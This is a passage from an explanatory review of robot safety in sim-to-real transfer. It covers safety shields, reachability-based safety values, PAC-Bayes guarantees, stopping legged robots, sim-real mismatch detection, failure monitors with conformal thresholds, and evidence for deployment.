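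A shield built for the wet floor would prevent the collision on both floors, but it would also slow the cart on dry floors, as training for the worst world would. It needs only a pessimistic friction value, the longest braking delay and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers can check those far more easily than they can check every action of a neural network, so a shield can be more trustworthy than the policy it supervises.

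### Leaving room to recover

Many shields only limit how fast the robot's current safety margin may shrink. A robot can satisfy such a rule and still be moving too fast to stop. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) therefore built a shield that checks a four-legged robot's whole stopping manoeuvre. At each step, the shield predicts how the robot would move if its commanded speed fell to zero, and calculates the robot's distance to each of 120 laser-scanner points at 20 future moments. It combines these 2,400 distances into one safety score, which it uses to calculate the smallest correction directly.

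The researchers trained policies with and without shields in simulated rooms, then moved them to rooms with different obstacles. A run failed if the robot fell or hit an obstacle or wall.

| Method | Failures, similar layout | Failures, narrower passages | Failures, new obstacle shapes and tighter gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 65.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| Shield that checks the present margin | 31.0% | 51.6% | 66.2% |
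| SAFTER | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |

Checking recovery helped, but SAFTER's failure rate still rose from 1.2% to 38.6% when only the obstacles changed. Its safety proof covers a simplified robot that follows commands smoothly, while the simulated robot walked on legs and received new commands ten times a second. Training also contributed, because the researchers had penalised the policy for needing correction. Without this penalty, the failure rate in the hardest room was 20.6%.

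On a real robot, SAFTER completed 22 of 30 trials in one obstacle course and 23 of 30 in another. The best rival methods completed 19 and 5, respectively. Cinun and Hu report only the number of successes, so the unsuccessful trials may include harmless timeouts as well as collisions. They leave moving obstacles to future work.

A shield must also look far enough ahead. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) simulated a choice between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with a deferred risk. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead, the final policy took the risky road and had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe run. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the chance was zero.

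A robot can still be in danger after it reaches its goal. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot had to jump across a gap. A shield that required only a safe crossing often got the robot across but left it liable to fall on landing. A shield that also required the robot to stay safe afterwards succeeded much more often in simulation, and the real robot landed safely with it.

### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

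The cart's shield uses a braking formula, but no simple formula tells a robot with only a camera whether it can still avoid the furniture. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, trained a neural network to make this judgement. Their method has three stages:

1. **Sim.** A *performance policy* learns to reach a target while a backup policy learns to avoid obstacles. Both train in simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture, where collisions do no harm.
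2. **Lab.** The robot practises in rooms that resemble the ones where it will work. The shield is always on, because this stage is meant to take place where a collision could do damage.
3. **Real.** The robot works in new rooms with the shield still on and no further training.

The first stage prepares the backup policy for the second stage. At the start, the robot often or always follows the backup policy, and the shield is off. The performance policy gradually takes over, and the shield intervenes more and more often. In the simpler test rooms, skipping this stage increased safety violations in the lab by 11% to 65%.

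The shield relies on *reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can reach or avoid. It starts from a safety margin, g, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle with a minus sign, so that −0.5 means half a metre of clearance and zero means contact. The network learns a safety value for each state s and action a:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{g(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

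Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. The minimum reflects the assumption that the robot takes the safest available action from then on, and the maximum selects the most dangerous moment on the resulting path. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, Q approaches a measure of how close the robot must come to an obstacle after action a, even if it then makes the best possible escape. Training starts with γ at 0.8, which gives more weight to immediate danger, and γ is then raised gradually.

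Unlike an ordinary cost function, which adds up harm over a run, this value records only the worst moment, so it suits tasks where a single collision is a failure. Suppose the shield's threshold is −0.10. If the best escape path after a proposed turn clears the wall by 20 centimetres, the turn's value is −0.20 and the robot may take it. If the best escape path clears the wall by only 5 centimetres, the value is −0.05 and the backup policy takes over. In these experiments, the backup policy could steer the robot and slow it to between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second, but could not stop it.

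The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues learned only from whether a failure had occurred. In the method of Hsu and colleagues, every step supplies a distance, so the network can learn from near misses. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with that critic and a similar one in five lab settings. They report in their summary up to 77% fewer safety violations in lab training and up to 38% fewer in testing, but their detailed results range from 4% to 77% fewer in training and from 26% to 54% fewer in testing.

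Choosing the threshold was difficult. In realistic simulated rooms, the robot succeeded in 67.8% of runs with a threshold of −0.05, 78.6% with −0.10 and 76.2% with −0.15. A cautious threshold sometimes made the backup policy steer the robot away from a narrow but passable gap and into a corner it could not get out of. In one real room, the backup policy intervened so persistently that the robot failed to reach its target in all three attempts, but it reached the target with a less cautious threshold.

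### A guarantee for new rooms

The method also gives a lower bound on how often the robot will succeed in rooms it has never seen. The bound comes from *PAC-Bayes* theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It applies to a range of policies instead of a single one. Before each run, the robot draws a random set of numbers that influences its route, for example whether it passes a table on the left or the right. The first stage fixes an initial probability distribution over these numbers, P₀, and lab training adjusts it to a new distribution, P. With probability at least 1−δ,

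$$R_{\text{new}}(P)\ \ge\ R_{\text{lab}}(P)-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

R_lab is the average success rate in the N lab rooms, and R_new is the expected rate in new ones. A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches its target without a collision. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far lab training has moved P from P₀. The subtraction is needed because training may have fitted the policy too closely to the lab rooms.

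With δ at 0.01, the bound subtracts at least 6.6 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and at least 19.5 for 100 rooms, even if lab training changes nothing. Few laboratories could furnish 1,000 rooms, so Hsu and colleagues simulated the lab stage too, using realistic room layouts and furniture.

The researchers then tested a real four-legged robot in ten rooms at Princeton University, three times in each. The bounds in the table come from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

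| Result | Guaranteed minimum | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target without a collision | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| No collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |

The shield accounted for much of the guarantee. An earlier PAC-Bayes method without a shield had a safety bound of 30.4%, and its robot avoided collisions in 43.3% of the real trials. Hsu and colleagues give bounds of 70% to 90% in their project summary, but the best safety bound in densely furnished rooms was 63%.

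A guaranteed safety rate of 70.8% still allows a collision in nearly three runs out of ten. The real robot collided in 4 of 30 runs, which would be too high a rate for a hospital. These trials are consistent with the bound but are a weak test of it, because 26 safe runs out of 30 are compatible with a true safety rate anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

The bound also assumes that the lab rooms and the real rooms come from the same probability distribution. The lab was simulated, so the simulated cameras, motors and furniture must represent the real ones. The researchers measured the real robot's dynamics to improve the match, and picked real rooms of similar layout and difficulty. They argue that a certificate is still useful if conditions change slightly, but the theorem doesn't quantify how much a given change would reduce safety. If the lab contained only furniture, the bound does not apply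 to a ward full of moving people.

Engineers can also correct a learned shield with real-world data. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a shield trained in simulation and then adjusted with 157 recordings of a real humanoid under remote control, so the robot did not have to explore on its own. But if the operator drove carefully, such recordings may contain few close calls, where a shield's accuracy matters most.

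### Shields for uncertain dynamics

People often don't move as a shield predicts. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) tested a comparable case with a four-legged robot and a small drone. The shields were trained on the assumption that the drone would fly straight at constant speed, but in the real test it turned towards the robot at random moments. When the drone turned into its path, the robot collided using a shield based on standard reachability analysis, but avoided the collision using one designed to allow for uncertain motion.

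Another approach is to learn a range for each unknown probability and plan for the worst value in it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a *violation budget*, the largest acceptable probability of breaking a safety rule during the run. In state s with remaining budget y, the shield permits an action a if it can assign a budget v(s′) to every possible next state so that

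$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\ \le\ y$$

𝒫(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities consistent with the data. Each v(s′) must be at least as large as an upper bound on the risk that remains from s′ even with the safest behaviour. The shield can also permit a random mixture of actions if the mixture as a whole stays within the budget.

Suppose the cart's budget is a 5% chance of collision, and a fast turn leads to a certain collision if the cart slides and to no further danger if it doesn't. In 100 test turns, the cart slides four times. A shield based on the best single estimate, 4%, would permit the turn. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10%, so a robust shield would not let the cart take this turn every time. After 1,000 turns with 40 slides, the interval is about 2.9% to 5.4%, which still extends above the budget. The robust shield could allow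 the turn without restriction only after something like 10,000 turns with 400 slides, when the interval is about 3.6% to 4.4%. The actual method needs even more data, because its confidence level must apply to all the transitions at once.

The team proves that every policy that obeys the shield stays within the budget under the worst probabilities in the set. They also prove that, under further assumptions, any safe policy has a counterpart that obeys the shield and earns nearly the same reward, so the shield is not needlessly strict. If the set contains the true probabilities, the guarantee also holds in the true environment. In the experiments, the team aimed for 95% confidence that it would hold there.

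Those experiments used small simulated worlds, including a version of Pac-Man. When data were scarce, shields based on single estimates often broke the safety limit, while the robust shields stayed within it. With very few samples, the uncertainty was sometimes so large that no robust shield could meet the limit.

The guarantee covers the environment that produced the samples. If engineers draw a million samples from a simulator with the wrong friction, their estimate will be very precise for the simulator but wrong for the real robot. Samples also cannot rule out unseen events, so the method requires a complete list of possible transitions or a known minimum probability for any transition that can occur.

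Collecting the data is also difficult because a strict shield can block the actions that would show whether it is too strict. Brorholt and colleagues recalculate the shield as an agent learns the probabilities, but they let the agent ignore it on about one step in twenty to gather data. In a simulated aircraft task, robust shields did not always produce the safest final policy, because they kept the agent on a familiar route and away from a possibly safer one. An agent working near people could not ignore its shield to gather data, because the unshielded steps could injure them.

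### When stopping causes a fall

The obvious backup action for a wheeled cart is to brake, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall, and that cutting the power may release a load. The survey describes three categories of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on after the stop. Emergency stops must generally belong to category 0 or 1.

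Conventional machine safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless, but a humanoid needs power and a working balance controller to stand still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Braking too sharply can topple the robot, so a stronger stop is not always safer. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before stopping.

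The team, from Siemens, built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid. A light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, covered the open side. When someone crossed it, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's own software brought the robot to a balanced stand. The mechanical stop took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. The team estimates a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, or nearly 1.3 if the radio message took as long as its timeout allows. At the walking speed used in the relevant standard, 1.6 metres per second, a person could cover about 2 metres in that time. The whole workspace measured 3 metres by 1.5, and the robot could also be walking towards the person.

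The robot stood still without falling in all twelve trials in which the team broke the radio link. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have a 7% chance of staying upright in all twelve. For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite an ordinary emergency stop whose power switches have about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. No such figure exists for the humanoid's balance controller, so the team could not certify the complete system.

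A robot can reduce this danger by avoiding states from which it could not stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the probability that a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. To get training data, they recorded a real G1 as it fetched and carried an object, copied its states into a simulator and ran the stopping routine from each one. The network could then trigger a stop before the chance of success fell too low, much as a mismatch detector can trigger a fallback.

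On five new recordings from the real robot, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states, but it would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones. The labels for safe and unsafe states also came from the simulator, so these figures do not measure how often the real robot would have fallen or hit something.

A mismatch in friction can also make the monitor less accurate. In simulation, its accuracy on unsafe states dropped from 88.8% to 74.7% when the friction range included much grippier floors. The robot's feet could no longer slip slightly as it stopped, so its forward motion tipped it over. Lower friction made little difference. So a friction value that is "safe" for the cart's shield could be the wrong choice for a humanoid.

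Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states would satisfy SIL 2, an industrial safety level. They reached that figure in simulation with a setting that also rejected 38% of safe states. But accuracy on simulated states does not show how often the complete system will fail on a real floor. A few months later, three of the same researchers concluded more cautiously in the Siemens study that such a monitor could reduce the risk but would not by itself support certification.

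### Going back instead of stopping

A robot arm on a fixed base can stop without falling over, but it may remain stuck in a dangerous position or never finish its task. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the arm retreat to an earlier position and try again. It leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a network that predicts how likely a hazard is and how soon it may happen. The network makes separate predictions for the arm, which may hit something or get stuck, and for objects, which may fall or tip over.

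A backup controller uses these predictions about once a second to let the arm continue, save its current position, or return it to a saved position with low predicted risk. Before the arm retreats, the system plans a path and checks it for collisions. After the retreat, the original policy resumes control and may take a different course, because its actions are partly random.

On a real robot, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% on average and kept roughly the same success rate. The tests covered folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs per task. The controller that decides when to retreat came straight from simulation, but the risk predictor first needed labelled images from the real setting.

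Simulated comparisons suggest that the retreat matters. With one base policy, a hazard such as a collision occurred in 20.8% of the arm's runs. Choosing a new action without moving back reduced this to 16.6%, while SafeLoop, which includes the retreat, reduced it to 5.2%. When the robot simply stopped at each predicted hazard, it completed almost no tasks.

A saved position has a low predicted risk but no formal guarantee of safety. After a retreat, the policy can make the same choice and return to the same hazard, so the system limits how often it retreats. Moving the arm back also does not undo changes to the scene, such as a broken cup. Near people, the collision check would have to include anyone who had moved into the space behind the arm. The three real tasks involved only household objects, so the 78% reduction does not measure how well the method would protect a person.

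## How can a mismatch be detected?

Engineers can find many mismatches before deployment by giving a simulator and a real robot the same commands and comparing how they respond, though this covers only the situations that engineers recorded. Once the robot is in use, a monitor can raise an alarm when something looks wrong, so that a backup controller can take over. However, monitors miss some failures and detect others too late to prevent harm.

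### Replaying the same commands

As in system identification, engineers can record the delivery cart as it accelerates to 1.5 metres per second and brakes, then send the same motor commands to the simulated cart from the same starting position. If the simulated cart stops within 0.2 metres and the real one needs 0.6, the simulator probably models friction or braking incorrectly. The policy doesn't run during the replay, so its corrections can't mask the error. *Physical AI* recommends this test when a robot overshoots, responds sluggishly or slips unexpectedly, because errors in dynamics need different remedies from gaps in the training situations.

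Aljalbout and colleagues define the *offline replay error* as

$$E_{\text{replay}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\rVert^2$$

where T is the number of steps and the two states are those of the simulated and real robots at step t. If the cart's positions differ by 2 centimetres at every step, the error is 4 square centimetres.

In *QuadVerse* (2026), researchers replayed a four-legged robot's joint commands in a standard simulator and found that the simulated joint angles differed from the real ones by an average of 0.127 radians, or about 7 degrees. A motor correction learned on flat ground halved this error but overcompensated on rough ground. Also reconstructing the real terrain in the simulator reduced the error to 0.043 radians. Retraining the walking policy in the corrected simulator then reduced the real robot's path errors by 47% on average, so the mismatch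 had been affecting how well the robot followed its path.

A large replay error does not always mean that the physics is badly wrong. *R2S-Eval* (2026) warns that a slight error in an object's starting position can change when the robot touches it, so commands that succeeded in reality may fail in simulation. Its replay procedure makes up to eight attempts with slightly different starting positions and stops at the first success. This is sensible for reconstructing a demonstration but would be biased as a test for mismatch, because it retries only when the simulation fails to reproduce the real success.

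Legged robots are even harder to compare this way because small differences grow with every step, and even two real runs with identical commands can diverge. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) compares the overall distribution of the robot's sensor readings in simulation and reality instead of matching the two paths moment by moment. Neither kind of comparison can reveal a hazard that was absent from the recording, such as a person in the corridor.

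### Agents that slid along walls

Engineers also need to know whether a policy that does better in simulation will do better in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested this for indoor navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). They measured the correlation between simulated and real scores:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

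Here x_i and y_i are the scores of policy i in simulation and reality, and the bars mark averages over all policies. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means the two sets of scores have no linear relationship.

The team trained nine agents by reinforcement learning in Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real buildings. They then scanned a laboratory containing cardboard obstacles so that each agent could attempt the same 15 routes in a simulation of the room and on a wheeled robot in the real one. The robot trials, with three attempts per route, took about 40 hours.

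Under the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. The main cause the researchers found was how the simulator, Habitat, handled collisions. Agents that hit a wall slid along it, so they had learned to cut corners by pushing into obstacles. This did not work on the real robot, because a bump sensor forced it to stop.

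The researchers turned sliding off and tested the same agents again in simulation. The simulation matched reality best with sliding off and no motor noise.

| Measure | Competition settings | Sliding off, no motor noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

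One camera-only agent, trained with sliding on, had a path-weighted score of 0.80 under the competition settings and 0.64 with sliding off. In the real world, it scored 0.61.

The improved correlations are probably slightly too high, because the team chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same real runs. With only nine agents, a measured correlation of 0.844 is also compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. But the sliding was plainly a flaw, and *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned it off so that agents could not exploit it.

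### High correlations and wrong levels

Some recent simulators have much higher correlations, mostly for robot arms with policies trained largely by imitation. *RoboWorld* (2026), which predicts video instead of calculating physics, reached 0.989 across eight policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reached 0.96 on picking up objects, measured against 752 real trials, but its estimates for opening and closing things were less certain because they were based on fewer real trials.

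A simulator can predict real performance well under one kind of change and poorly under another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real runs and found average correlations between simulated and real performance of 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. One simulator's correlation was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the robot's instructions, but 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. With five policies, though, even a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation slightly below zero.

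Correlation also ignores the absolute level of the scores, which is what a safety limit depends on. Suppose three versions of the cart collide in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs but in 3%, 6% and 9% of real ones. The correlation is 1, and all three versions meet a 5% limit in simulation, but only one meets it in reality. In *DREAM* (2026), the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, yet the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones.

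For choosing between policies, *SimFoundry* (2026) adds a measure called *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real-world score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. The result is zero if the simulator ranked every pair correctly, and small if it misordered only policies that perform almost equally in reality.

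Simulated reward can be a poor guide to real performance, even among versions of a policy from a single training run. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) studied humanoid walking policies whose rewards had levelled off. Khor and Weng propose ranking policies by their worst average reward if the robot's states differed from the simulated ones by up to a set amount, and they report that this predicted real results better. Their proof is less convincing than their experiments. It relies on the worst-case estimate having a lower variance, but for a robot that stays upright 90% of the time, lowering the estimate to 70% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.21.

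All these checks need a score that includes the harm being checked for. Peng and colleagues' robot-arm simulator predicted success well but hardly predicted safety violations at all. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) had a four-legged robot search a university building for objects, using a planning system instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The robot succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, compared with 53.9% in simulation, a gap that chance alone could explain. But in two trials the operator had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through a glass wall, and in five it entered an area that was off limits.

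### States that look alike

An agent cannot detect some mismatches because its observations leave out what makes the real situation different. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the policy receives the same input whether the vehicle behind is an ambulance or a van, so the car doesn't pull over for the ambulance.

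The team calls a simulator state a *blind spot* if the policy's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like it. They find blind spots with feedback from a person, who either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects it. One correction is enough to prove that a state is a blind spot, but no number of uneventful visits can prove that it is safe, because the action might be unacceptable on the next visit, for example if an ambulance is present. Demonstrations are more ambiguous, because a person who acts differently from the agent may prefer another acceptable action.

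A statistical method first estimates how reliable these labels are. A classifier then predicts which unvisited states are likely to be blind spots, so that the agent can ask for help there. This works only if the agent's observations contain some sign of the blind spot. The car may not recognise an ambulance, but it may detect a large white vehicle. The delivery cart's scanner misses the frame of a bed, but the cart could still learn to call a porter when it detects four thin legs in a certain arrangement.

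The researchers tested the method in two video games in which the agent could not see an important property, such as whether a falling fruit was good or bad. A program that knew the right actions stood in for the person. When it objected only to serious mistakes, corrections worked better than demonstrations, because an expert who stays away from bad fruit never shows the agent what to do near it. In a version of Flappy Bird, an agent that never asked for help scored −316, while one that had learned from corrections scored −125 and asked for help 14% of the time. An agent that had learned from demonstrations, with the program reviewing each difference in action, scored −373, which was worse than never asking, because it had learned to treat dangerous states as safe.

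Real corrections would be harder to collect. A person would have to follow the cart round the ward, let it approach hazards and still intervene in time.

### Four warning signals

Once a robot is working, a monitor can calculate a warning score at every step. *Unfamiliar-input scores* measure how far an observation lies from those in the training data. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance:

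$$z=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here x is the observation, μ is the training average, and Σ describes how much the readings varied and which of them varied together. If the cart's speed in training averaged 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, a speed of 1.6 is three standard deviations from the average and scores 9 when speed is the only reading considered.

*Disagreement scores* compare the predictions of several models, as SPiDR does in training. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a related score for policies that plan several actions ahead, which rises when a policy's new plan contradicts its previous one. *Prediction-error scores* measure the difference between the next state a dynamics model predicted and the state that occurred. *Progress monitors* check whether the robot is getting closer to finishing its task.

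*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested versions of the first three on a simulated moon lander, introducing nine kinds of fault. The last column below gives the probability that a detector gave a higher score to a randomly chosen moment after the fault began than to a normal moment from the same part of a run. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Signal | What it measures | What it can miss | Average result |
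|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Distance from the training observations | Familiar readings that are out of date, or that need a different action | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Disagreement | Differences between models' predictions | Errors that all the models share | 0.72 |
| Prediction error | Difference between predicted and actual next state | Unfamiliar states with normal dynamics, and faults that no action has yet exposed | 0.87 |
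| Progress | Advance towards the goal | Harm on a run that is otherwise going well | Not tested |

The type of fault mattered more than these averages suggest. The best detector for each fault scored above 0.99 on noisy or missing sensor readings, but no detector exceeded 0.70 when observations arrived late, because a reading from ten steps ago is still an ordinary reading. The hardest fault changed the lander's movement only when the main engine fired, and the best score on it was 0.64. That score somewhat understates the detectors' performance, because the benchmark also counted moments when the engine was off as abnormal.

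Wet floors pose the same difficulty for the cart. While it rolls at a steady speed, its position and speed look normal and the dynamics model predicts them well. The prediction error rises only when the cart brakes or turns, and by then it is already sliding. Testing the brakes gently at the ward door would reveal the wet floor earlier.

An unfamiliar observation may also be harmless. For example, a new curtain may raise the score more than a patient stepping backwards. And a policy can pursue the wrong goal among familiar objects without triggering any of the first three signals.

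### Thirty false alarms a minute

To turn a score into an alarm, engineers must choose a threshold. Suppose a monitor checks the cart 50 times a second and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of normal checks. That sounds accurate, but it amounts to

$$50\times 60\times 0.01=30$$

false alarms a minute. Neighbouring checks are similar, so many of these alarms would come in bursts, but the staff would still soon switch the monitor off.

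Even a very good detector can have this problem. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a fall predictor for a humanoid robot that misclassified only 0.06% of stable states in simulation. At 50 checks a second, that is 1.8 misclassifications a minute, though the rate may be lower in ordinary walking, where pushes and slips are rarer than in the simulation.

The threshold should therefore limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. *Conformal calibration* does this with a set of n normal runs. Engineers record the highest score in each run and sort these maxima from lowest to highest. For a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the maximum at position

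$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), n was 19 and α was 0.05, so k was 19 and the threshold was the highest score from any of the runs. If a twentieth normal run comes from the same conditions, each of the twenty is equally likely to have the highest maximum. The new run therefore has at most a one in twenty chance of raising a false alarm. A rate of 1% would need at least 99 calibration runs.

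This guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. A monitor that produced random numbers would also meet the 5% limit, but it would miss about 95% of failures. The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With 19 runs, the resulting threshold has about a 14% chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 10%.

Scores can also change during a run when nothing is wrong. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that prediction errors tend to rise towards the end of a normal run, or when the robot touches something. Some monitors, such as *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), therefore use a threshold that varies with time. This works better for a robot arm that repeats one task than for a cart that may have to wait two minutes for a lift, because the cart's timing differs between runs.

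### When the calibration runs come from somewhere else

The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any of the probabilities. Deployment often breaks this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the environment and operators' behaviour as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in use.

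Suppose that no calibration run on the cart's test floor scored above 8, but reflections from the hospital's polished floor push the score to 10 on most harmless runs. Most runs would then raise false alarms. Missing a real failure is more dangerous. If a darker corridor gives the camera less detail and lowers all the scores, a real failure might reach only 7 and raise no alarm. Longer runs also weaken the guarantee, because the score has more chances to peak in a twenty-minute delivery than in a two-minute test.

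False-alarm rates can be high on real robots. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) set its thresholds by conformal calibration, but one detector of unfamiliar inputs still flagged about 60% of successful real-robot runs.

A burst of alarms can be evidence of a mismatch. If the cart's first ten hospital runs took place under the same conditions as its 19 calibration runs, the chance that six or more would score above the highest calibration run is less than one in 2,000. Engineers who saw that many should suspect that the hospital differs from the test floor, even if all ten deliveries went well. They could then recalibrate on the ward with someone supervising the cart. But if the floor was wet during the recalibration runs, sliding would count as normal under the new threshold.

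### Is the monitor only a clock?

Tests of failure monitors can make them look better than they are. Many studies, including *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, count a failure as detected if the alarm sounds at any point in the failed run. Successful runs usually end when the robot finishes, but failed ones continue until a time limit. In one example, a robot pushing a chair succeeded after 16 steps, while a failed attempt lasted 48. An alarm set to sound at step 24 would flag only the failed attempt, without using any sensor.

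In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). FIPER combines an unfamiliar-input score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next actions. They compared the two on *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, where the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER scored 0.712.

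In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, the researchers changed only the rule for ending a run, and the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965. They also cite a progress monitor whose score fell from 0.979 to 0.637 in a test that controlled for how much of each run it had observed. A robot that takes too long may well be in trouble, so elapsed time is a legitimate clue, but it comes late. When Li and colleagues used a measure that rewards early alarms, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks.

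A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.533 on the T-shaped block task, barely better than guessing, and 0.60 and 0.67 on two other tasks.

### Warnings on real robots

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, monitor the activity inside a policy's network. They split this activity into simpler features, some of which correspond to recognisable facts, such as the gripper being near a bowl. The monitor raises an alarm when the pattern of features differs from that of successful runs, and the features that differ suggest why. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the robot is probably closing its gripper too early.

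On a real robot arm working at a stove, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs. The median warning came 2 seconds before the operator stopped the robot. In a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures. These samples are small, and 8 of 11 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 39% to 94%. The monitor also learned from examples of failure, so it may do worse on kinds of failure missing from those examples.

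Two seconds would be more than enough for some robots to stop. The delivery cart, moving at 1.5 metres per second on a wet floor, needs about 0.9 seconds, including a 0.1-second delay. The missed failures are the larger concern because the backup controller would receive no signal.

The humanoid fall predictor gives much less warning. In simulation, it raised the alarm an average of 0.41 seconds before the robot hit the ground. Training it to react earlier increased the warning to 0.70 seconds but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.06% to 0.16%. On a real Unitree G1, Meng and colleagues report that strong pushes reliably set off the predictor and gentle ones never did, but they don't say how many pushes they tested. The complete system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and the predictor must be retrained if the robot gets a new walking policy. The warning gives the robot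 time to turn its head and hands away from the floor, but 0.41 seconds is too short for most bystanders to get out of the way.

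## What evidence can justify deploying a policy?

Shields and monitors limit the harm a bad policy can do, but someone must still decide whether to deploy it. The most direct evidence is a record of real runs without a failure. Three hundred such runs show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only under the test conditions. Simulated runs or data from an older policy can make real testing shorter or less dangerous, but they require further assumptions.

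### Counting clean runs

If a policy fails on a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so such a record would be unusual for a policy that fails at least that often. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

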